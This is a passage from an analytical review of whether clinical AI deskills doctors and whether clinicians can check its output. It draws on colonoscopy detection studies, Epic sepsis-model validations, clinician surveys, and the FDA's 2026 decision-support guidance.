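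The detection rate on days with AI was also unexpectedly low. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same endoscopists had achieved before they had it. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall on days without AI, or the endoscopists had become less thorough both with and without it.

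The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The women had started much higher, and people who do unusually well for three months tend to do less well in the next three. This regression to the mean could explain why those who started highest fell most, but not why the average for all 19 fell.

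*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the results, because the endoscopists did not find significantly fewer adenomas per patient or fewer advanced ones. This criticism is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was proportionally about as large as the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, stayed the same (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). If the endoscopists did miss more adenomas, they seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous ones.

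If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on the trials that persuaded hospitals to buy the software. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in those trials often worked both with and without AI. If using AI made them worse at the unaided examinations, the trials compared AI with weakened unaided performance and exaggerated its benefit.

### Norway: no clear change after the AI was removed

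Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted patients in whom the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The endoscopists estimated the size by eye, comparing the polyp with an instrument, and no pathologist had to confirm that it was an adenoma.

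| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived (Poland) or was gone (Norway) | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, unaided after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group's polyp detection rate changed significantly between the two unaided phases. The inexperienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in who did the examinations rather than learning. The odds ratio, which takes account of who did each examination, is close to 1. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, so the better ones counted for more. If every endoscopist had kept their starting rate, the group would have found polyps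 in about 170 of the 476 patients in that phase, compared with the 173 in whom it did find them.

The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced endoscopists, the lower end of the interval (0.76) corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a 5-point rise, so the study could easily have missed a decline of 2 or 3 points.

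### Why the two results might differ

Chance alone may explain the difference between the two studies. The odds-ratio intervals for experienced endoscopists overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a fall of about 2 to 5 points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, odds ratios at least this far apart would occur about 7% of the time.

Pedersen and colleagues prefer another explanation. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists still had the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore last only as long as clinicians keep using the AI.

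A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed one hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. For three years the same doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists whose initial detection rate was 25% or more improved, and the others stayed about the same.

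The Japanese study was not randomised either, and doctors may have improved for other reasons over its three years, which could hide some harm from AI. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. Such differences seem the more likely explanation, but they would mean that the matching of patients failed on something important. The trend in unaided work is reliable only if these differences stayed constant over the three years.

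The Norwegian experts may also not have become dependent on the AI, since their detection rate did not rise when they had it. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and used it little, in which case losing it shouldn't have made them worse.

The choice of outcome could matter as much. The Polish measure included adenomas of every size, while the Norwegian one left out anything under 5 mm. Since the Polish endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, the extra adenomas they missed may have been mostly tiny, and the Norwegian study would not have counted those. If so, both results could be right, and the harm to patients would be smaller than you would expect from a 6-point fall. But the Norwegian measure also included serrated polyps, which are flat and easy to miss, and the Polish measure left most of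 them out. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss might be greater for these polyps, because finding them takes more mental effort.

The Norwegian odds ratios for the two unaided phases do not adjust for differences between patients, which could bias the results in either direction. In the experienced group, the share of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Endoscopists find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change alone would lower the group's detection rate by about 0.8 points, most of the 1.1-point fall. In the inexperienced group, patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make finding a polyp more likely. These endoscopists had also been in the study for about two years by then, long enough to improve with ordinary experience.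 The change in patients and the added experience could hide a modest loss of skill in this group.

Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for randomised crossover trials. To detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25% with 80% power, a trial would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group, before allowing for differences between endoscopists. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did about 1,050 in each phase.

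### Lost practice or lost attention

Lost practice is a poor explanation for the decline in the Polish study. The endoscopists had decades of experience, the decline appeared within about three months, and 47% of diagnostic colonoscopies were still unaided after the software arrived. That figure excludes screening examinations, so unaided practice may have fallen further than it suggests. Even so, people who have done a procedure thousands of times don't usually lose the skill in three months.

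Lost attention fits the speed of the change better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. But endoscopists can see whether the software is on, so anyone who had merely relaxed because of its boxes should have concentrated again without them. Grover's suggestion that their search habits changed fits more of the facts. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which both teams cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI. If they searched in the same narrower way on days without it, they would miss more. The experiment did not test whether months of using AI change how endoscopists search without it, so it is still a guess that the habit carries over.

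The Norwegian result fits either no loss or a habit that faded soon after the software was removed. It is less consistent with skill lost through lack of practice, since a slow recovery should have lowered the average for the last phase. The researchers would have needed some unaided examinations during the AI phase, as the Polish study had, to distinguish a faded habit from no effect. A trial with AI-off days during use, followed by complete removal, could measure unaided performance both during AI use and afterward.

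### Trainees and other specialties

Studies of trainees are more encouraging than the worry about never-skilling suggests. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more flat, easily missed polyps (12.5% against 7.1%) and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, although the times were missing for 38% of examinations.

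Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the endoscopists to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. That is plausible, but six doctors are too few to show it. The confidence intervals look narrow because the study included 6,000 patients, but one naturally careful doctor among the three trained with AI could account for much of the gap. Even if each of those three had outperformed all three of the others, that result would happen by chance one time in 20.

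AI can also teach in other fields. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised closing a kidney wound with a surgical robot on a laboratory model, and one group saw the path an expert's instruments would take. That group still did better in three sessions without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

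In each of these tasks the trainee still does the work, and the AI supplies a cue that the trainee can compare with what they see or do. Trainees may learn less when the AI gives them a finished answer. The medical student Simar Bajaj and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran give an example in a *Guardian* essay, summarised in the Chinese news report *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (凤凰网, 2026). Trainees asked to list possible diagnoses used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, but they can now get a nearly perfect list from a chatbot at once. None of the colonoscopy, suturing or ultrasound studies tests how getting a finished answer affects a trainee's reasoning.

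Most of the evidence on qualified staff outside endoscopy is self-reported. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a radiation oncology service that used AI to plan treatment. One staff member said "I've gotten slower without it", and several others agreed. A physicist who always checked the AI's plans admitted to self-doubt even when disagreeing with them. Self-doubt is a different problem from lost skill, because someone can still spot an error and then fail to act on it. The service also asked a couple of its planners to make a plan from scratch without AI, but an informal workshop exercise with so few people can't show how much skill they had lost. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

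### How far polyps can stand in for reasoning

Spotting a polyp is a perceptual task with a visible target, so the colonoscopy studies are only indirect evidence about whether doctors can check opaque reasoning. They show whether doctors keep the habit of looking for polyps. Whether or not performance declines, the result would not settle whether doctors can still question a diagnosis or a risk score.

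Casner and colleagues (2014) provide the evidence that automation harms pilots' judgement more than their manual skills. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan the instruments well, though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

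Finding polyps is closer to scanning instruments, and questioning an AI's diagnosis is closer to recognising a failed instrument. If the comparison holds, doctors' reasoning could suffer even where their ability to find polyps does not, and the Norwegian and Japanese results would be less reassuring than they seem. But the comparison is loose, because pilots know roughly what the autopilot is doing, and doctors reading a deep network's output often lack that knowledge. The aviation evidence is also mixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which pilots' manual flying, too, had suffered from lack of practice.

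### Practice with the AI off

American rules require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to practise regularly. Pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they may do in a simulator. The Federal Aviation Administration also advises them to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly by hand. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. They also take a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

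The reactor rules require a minimum number of shifts, which keeps people in practice, and tests, which show whether the practice has worked. Medicine could copy one without the other, and a hospital that schedules AI-off days but never measures performance on them has only the first.

Most hospital measures so far are less formal. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment as they introduce AI. At Banner Health, an American hospital group, every AI tool goes through a review before trainees may use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). One radiation oncologist in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* made at least one treatment plan a week without the AI and called it "sharpening the blade". Another participant doubted that management would accept such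 a rule when the AI made the team 15% faster.

In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They expect some change in skills but don't regard it as harmful in itself. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees and special teaching on serrated polyps.

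Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures in a trial comparing clinicians who practise without AI with clinicians who don't. The colonoscopy studies come closest, though by accident. After the software arrived, endoscopists in both Poland and Japan did about half of the counted examinations without it, which is far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule. Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If AI caused the Polish decline, working without AI about half the time was not enough to prevent it.

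AI-off days may need to include feedback. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp on such a day usually never finds out, so they practise without being corrected. A hospital could instead leave the software running silently and show the endoscopist after the examination what it had marked and they had missed. The hospital would then have to decide what to do for a patient whose polyp only the software detected. Showing the marks just before the endoscopist withdraws the instrument would solve that problem but make the examination longer.

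Some doctors doubt that keeping up fallback skills will be necessary for long. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes how Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example shows that a fallback skill can become unnecessary once the new technique can deal with its own failures. However, keyhole surgeons can generally see a complication, whereas an endoscopist gets no sign that the software has missed a polyp.

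## How clinicians check AI in daily practice

Evidence about everyday checking is less direct than evidence from experiments, where researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice or switch it off to see how clinicians manage. Electronic record systems log which drafts clinicians use, what they change and which alerts they dismiss, but rarely why. Researchers can also watch clinicians at work, reanalyse a hospital's past data, or ask clinicians what they do. These sources suggest that clinicians can catch an error that looks wrong in a single patient, but not a fault that appears only across many patients.

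### Edited messages and notes

Some American health systems now use an LLM to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through online portals. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or ignore it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt the drafts eased their workload.

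Frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking. A doctor who shortens every draft has an edit rate of 100% but may never have opened a patient's record. Another doctor may check the record, find the draft correct and send it unchanged. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent. This doesn't measure how important an edit is, since correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes one character, while a friendlier greeting might change twenty.

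A clinician can notice some AI mistakes just by reading the patient's message. For example, the clinician can often tell who wrote it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation with messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from adults writing on their behalf. GPT-4 recognised only 76% of the adults' messages as written by an adult.

Missing context is harder to notice. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing work. A doctor who knows the patient may remember her kidney disease and see that the draft ignores it. A colleague covering for that doctor would have to open the record, and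 nothing in a polished draft shows the need to do so.

Checking AI-written text removes errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence read oddly, which helps the reader notice them, but omissions don't.

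In simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, which would add up to 90 minutes for a day with 20 patients. The review found few measurements of the editing burden. Logs of reading time could reveal some missed checks. The GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged about 29 sentences, which would take almost two minutes to read. A doctor who signs such a note after 20 seconds can't have read all of it. But a note that stays open for five minutes hasn't necessarily been read, because the doctor may be on the telephone.

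### A general practitioner and three patients

*When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes what one doctor did when an LLM's answers surprised him. Junsheng Sun, a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years of experience, kept notes for three months on his use of an assistant built into his hospital's office software. He understood the assistant to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. He and Yuhao Sun of Lancaster University then chose three cases to analyse.

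The first patient felt tired after taking moxifloxacin, an antibiotic. The assistant answered that fatigue is a known side effect and suggested basic monitoring. Sun could check the general claim in a drug reference, but neither the reference nor the assistant could show whether this patient's tiredness came from the drug or the infection.

The second was a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited disorder in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described the same drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe". Sun could see the contradiction without knowing how the model worked, and he turned to drug references he trusted. If the assistant had written only "generally safe", he would have had no such warning.

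The third patient was in hospital with a complicated illness. The assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, as the most likely diagnosis and acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, second. Sun consulted colleagues and an outside specialist, who supported a diagnosis of myelitis, and the patient received corticosteroids. After Sun uploaded more records, the assistant gave a confident justification that cited an MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1". Sun didn't remember this from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had made it up, but he then found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

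Sun could check whether the finding was in the record because he had a phrase to search for. The answer didn't show whether the assistant had taken it from a radiology report or a colleague's note, or had inferred it. The source matters because a neurologist's note may contain an interpretation of the scan that the radiologist did not share. Sun also couldn't tell how much the phrase had influenced the ranking, or which other findings the assistant had passed over.

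Sun investigated because the phrase surprised him. Sun and Sun warn that the opposite mistake, when a model's guess reads like a fact from the patient's chart, is more dangerous because a doctor would have less reason to check it. They recommend labelling each claim with the type and date of its source, and separating recorded facts from the model's inferences.

This is one doctor's account of cases he helped choose, so it can't show how common such problems are. Sun and Sun report that the assistant was often helpful for quick recall and that the two kinds of trouble were occasional. They also note that checking took time and shifted effort from reasoning about the patient to auditing sources. That is manageable for one puzzling inpatient, but less so for every patient in a busy clinic.

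### Why some radiologists question an AI and others ignore it

Clinicians don't always check an AI result that surprises them. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital. One department used an AI tool for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating bone age. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgement without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain.

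The radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They made the effort to work out how the AI's claim related to what they already knew and saw, a practice Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not incorporate the AI's results into their decisions.

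All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone can't explain the difference. The lung radiologists couldn't inspect their tool's reasoning, but they had a way to follow up when they disagreed with it. But the departments also differed in their tasks and tools, so the fieldwork can't show that interrogation would have worked equally well in the other two.

The other radiologists had disengaged from the AI rather than accepting whatever it said. This doesn't mean they had stopped paying attention to their patients. Ignoring a poor tool may be a sensible way to save time, but if the tool is good, patients lose the benefit and the hospital pays for a second opinion that nobody uses.

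In a British study, *Professional expectations and patient expectations concerning the development of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Winter and Carusi (2022) spoke with people developing tools to diagnose pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. One tool had produced a measurement that correlated well with patients' outcomes but didn't fit a clinician's understanding of the disease. He asked the central question of interrogation: had he misunderstood the disease, or was the algorithm measuring a stand-in for something else? A doctor can begin to answer this by going back to the scan, but would need data from many patients to settle it.

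### A fault that no single patient could reveal

Sánchez contrasts explicit contradictions, which a clinician can recognise at the bedside, with a fault in a sepsis model that went undetected in routine use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's first sepsis model gave hospital patients a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

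The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 4 and 9, and three without it score 2, 5 and 7. The 9 is higher than all three of those scores and the 4 is higher than only one, so the patient with sepsis has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

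The AUC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets the alarm, but clinicians' experience does. The Michigan researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6 or more. Their published totals give this breakdown of 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

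The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The lack of an alert was almost uninformative, because 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

A doctor who cared for 100 of these patients would have seen about 18 alerts, 16 of them false. About seven of the patients would have had sepsis, and the model would have flagged two of them. A much better model that caught 60% of cases would flag about four of the seven on average, but about one time in ten it would flag two or fewer by chance. So even a doctor who kept careful count would struggle to tell a poor model from a decent one.

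Most doctors would have no reason to count missed cases, because a missed case produces no alert to investigate. When a patient without an alert develops sepsis, the team treats the sepsis, and nothing prompts anyone to look up the earlier score. False alarms are also hard to identify. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and never becomes seriously ill, the doctor can't tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

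The model could also seem more accurate at the bedside than it was. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics might then see an alert and take it as independent confirmation, when the model was partly responding to the doctor's own order.

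To deal with this, the Michigan researchers removed scores from patients whom the model had flagged only after a clinician had intervened. They also used a clinical definition of sepsis, whereas Epic had relied on billing codes. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that isn't clinically meaningful.

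Alerts are most useful for patients whom clinicians would otherwise have treated too late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. The others either did not have sepsis or got timely antibiotics anyway.

The first model used a form of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, so its failure can't be blamed on deep learning. Epic kept the details secret, but even a doctor who knew every weight couldn't have worked out from them that the model missed two-thirds of cases. Finding that out required comparing the model's predictions with an independent definition of sepsis in thousands of patients. Publishing the formula would have made this comparison easier for researchers, but they would still have had to do it.

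### The second sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a replacement that is harder to follow. It combines the results of many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model on the same patients. The more complex model did better at every site, so a hospital that chose the older one for its simpler formula would have had worse predictions.

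With the new model, the same score can mean different things at different health systems, and bedside checks can't reveal this. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert in the first but not in the second. A doctor who moved between them would see no sign on the screen that the score's meaning had changed. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

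By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first model, four years after the Michigan study.

A result that is good for a hospital can still look bad to its staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second model in two ways, using 31,951 stays in three Massachusetts hospitals. The first evaluation judged the model once per stay, by the patient's highest score (for patients who developed sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before it began). The second judged it hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

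| | Judged once per stay | Judged hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of positive predictions followed by sepsis | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

If a patient's score stays high all day and no sepsis follows, the first method counts one false alarm and the second counts many. Managers who choose a model are likely to see figures from the first method, but the second is closer to what the nurse who answers the alerts experiences. The hospitals in this study used a version that had not been adjusted to their patients. Wong and colleagues tested adjusted versions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over the next four hours, so the gap is not always this wide.

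Clinicians were dismissing many alerts long before these models arrived. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Those alerts came from fixed rules rather than AI, but in both cases a count of dismissals doesn't show how carefully clinicians checked. If 24 of every 25 sepsis alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses all 25 unread will be right 24 times, and so will a nurse who examines every patient but misses the one true case. To tell them apart, a hospital has to link each dismissal to what the clinician did beforehand and what happened to the patient afterwards.

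Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for several hours after they have dealt with it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alarms earlier on, and muting these also hides the later, correct alert. A doctor could examine the patient, correctly find no sepsis, mute the alarm and then miss the next warning because of the muting rule.

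### What clinicians say they do

In surveys, most clinicians say they check AI outputs. Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference software and AI-based decision support, commissioned the polling company Ipsos in March 2026 to survey 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of the clinicians say they verify outputs, mostly by consulting trusted databases or opening the cited sources. The databases it names include UpToDate, a Wolters Kluwer product.

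The reported figure doesn't show how often clinicians verify, since someone who looks up one answer in twenty could truthfully report taking this step. Of the same clinicians, 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without an outside source. Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Healthcare Dive that the number who can't reliably spot wrong answers could be higher than the survey suggests. For example, an AI might cite one accurate study and leave out others that point to a different treatment. The experiments with planted errors also give reason to doubt the clinicians' confidence.

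Few clinicians seem to get much guidance from their employers. Only 27% of those surveyed knew of a published AI policy at their workplace. Of that group, 35%, or about 9% of all the clinicians surveyed, knew of guidelines for validating the accuracy of AI output. The rest may still check carefully, but they have to decide for themselves which outputs to check and how.

### What clinicians fear

The same survey is the source of the widely repeated statistic that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses are worried about losing skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes both numbers without naming the sponsor. With samples this small, the 7-point difference between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) gives the question as "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which doesn't specify whose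 skills, so a doctor who is confident in her own abilities but worried about her students would count towards the 77%.

A larger survey asked about these separately. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,163 of them answered the question about skills. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% had at least mild concern about skill loss. The share who were somewhat or very concerned depended on whose skills they were thinking of:

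| Concerned about loss of skills in | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Their colleagues | 40% |
| Themselves | 28% |

The share of physicians who are worried about themselves is much lower than the headline figure of 77%. Those who aren't worried may know that they still practise the skills that matter, or they may underestimate their own risk. Physicians in their first ten years of practice were more worried about themselves (35%) than those with more than thirty years' experience (21%), which makes sense if they have had less time to build skill and expect to work with AI for longer.

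Much of this worry is probably about the future. Only 17% of physicians in the survey used AI to help with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarise research and 30% to write documents such as discharge instructions and care plans. Most could not yet have lost diagnostic skill by relying on AI for diagnosis at work, although some may fear losing other skills, such as summarising a case.

Winter and Carusi heard similar concerns about tools still in development. They ran one workshop with about ten professionals, most of them involved in building the tools, and one focus group with six patients, four carers and a representative of a patient charity. A radiologist feared that the AI would become so good that doctors would trust their own skill less and less. He expected this to affect the next generation of doctors rather than the current one. One patient asked how a clinician could learn without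 being able to question the AI about its diagnoses.

A clinician in the workshop was more relaxed. He didn't feel he needed to know exactly how an algorithm worked if he could test it and had "seen it in action a few times". Winter and Carusi suggest that he may have been comfortable because he was helping to develop the tools. His wish to test the algorithm is sound, but the sepsis model shows that seeing it used on a few patients can reveal little.

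In Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues' (2026) *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, 16 health professionals tried a prototype that summarised a year of simulated data on exercise, sleep and blood pressure. They valued the quick overviews but raised concerns about over-reliance and possible deskilling. The summaries also anchored how they explored the data, so a busy clinician might miss a trend that the summary left out. A single session with a prototype can't show whether clinicians would lose the ability to read the charts unaided.

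None of these surveys and interviews measured anyone's skill, so clinicians' worry about losing skills is not evidence that they have lost them. They may worry because they have noticed their own skills declining, or because they have read about the Polish colonoscopy study. Someone who has lost a skill may also not know it until the AI is unavailable. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort could come from lost skill, slower work, or a reasonable wish for a second opinion.

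## Laws and professional rules that rely on the clinician's check

Doctors could not have discovered from their own patients how poor Epic's first sepsis model was, but regulators still count on them to catch AI errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device because a professional can review it. The rules mostly require developers and hospitals to make checking possible, and rarely require anyone to show that clinicians catch errors.

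### The American test for decision-support software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers of devices may need the FDA's permission before they can sell them, but developers of exempt software do not. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- **Data:** it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
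- **Information:** it displays or analyses medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or guidelines.
- **Support:** it supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- **Independent review:** its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the independent-review condition, the developer must intend the software to make review possible, but doesn't have to show that doctors carry out the review or that it catches mistakes when they do.

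The FDA explains how it applies the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance but not legally binding. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends that developers state the software's intended users, patients and input data. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies. Each output should include relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. In some cases developers may need to test usability, which is the closest the guidance comes to a request for evidence about the clinician's check.

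These recommendations apply regardless of the software's complexity, so even a deep network could qualify. The FDA wants professionals to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, but it accepts much less than having them redo the reasoning.

The FDA also says in the guidance that automation bias is worse when a decision is urgent. It considers software for time-critical decisions unable to meet the independent-review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. That is sensible, but professionals can miss errors even when they have time. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and planted errors still misled many of them.

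### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The law firm Cooley calls the updates incremental in its commentary *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), but two of them affect how clinicians check AI output.

The first concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still reads the support condition as covering software that offers options rather than a single specific answer. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes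 this as a more relaxed reading of the law.

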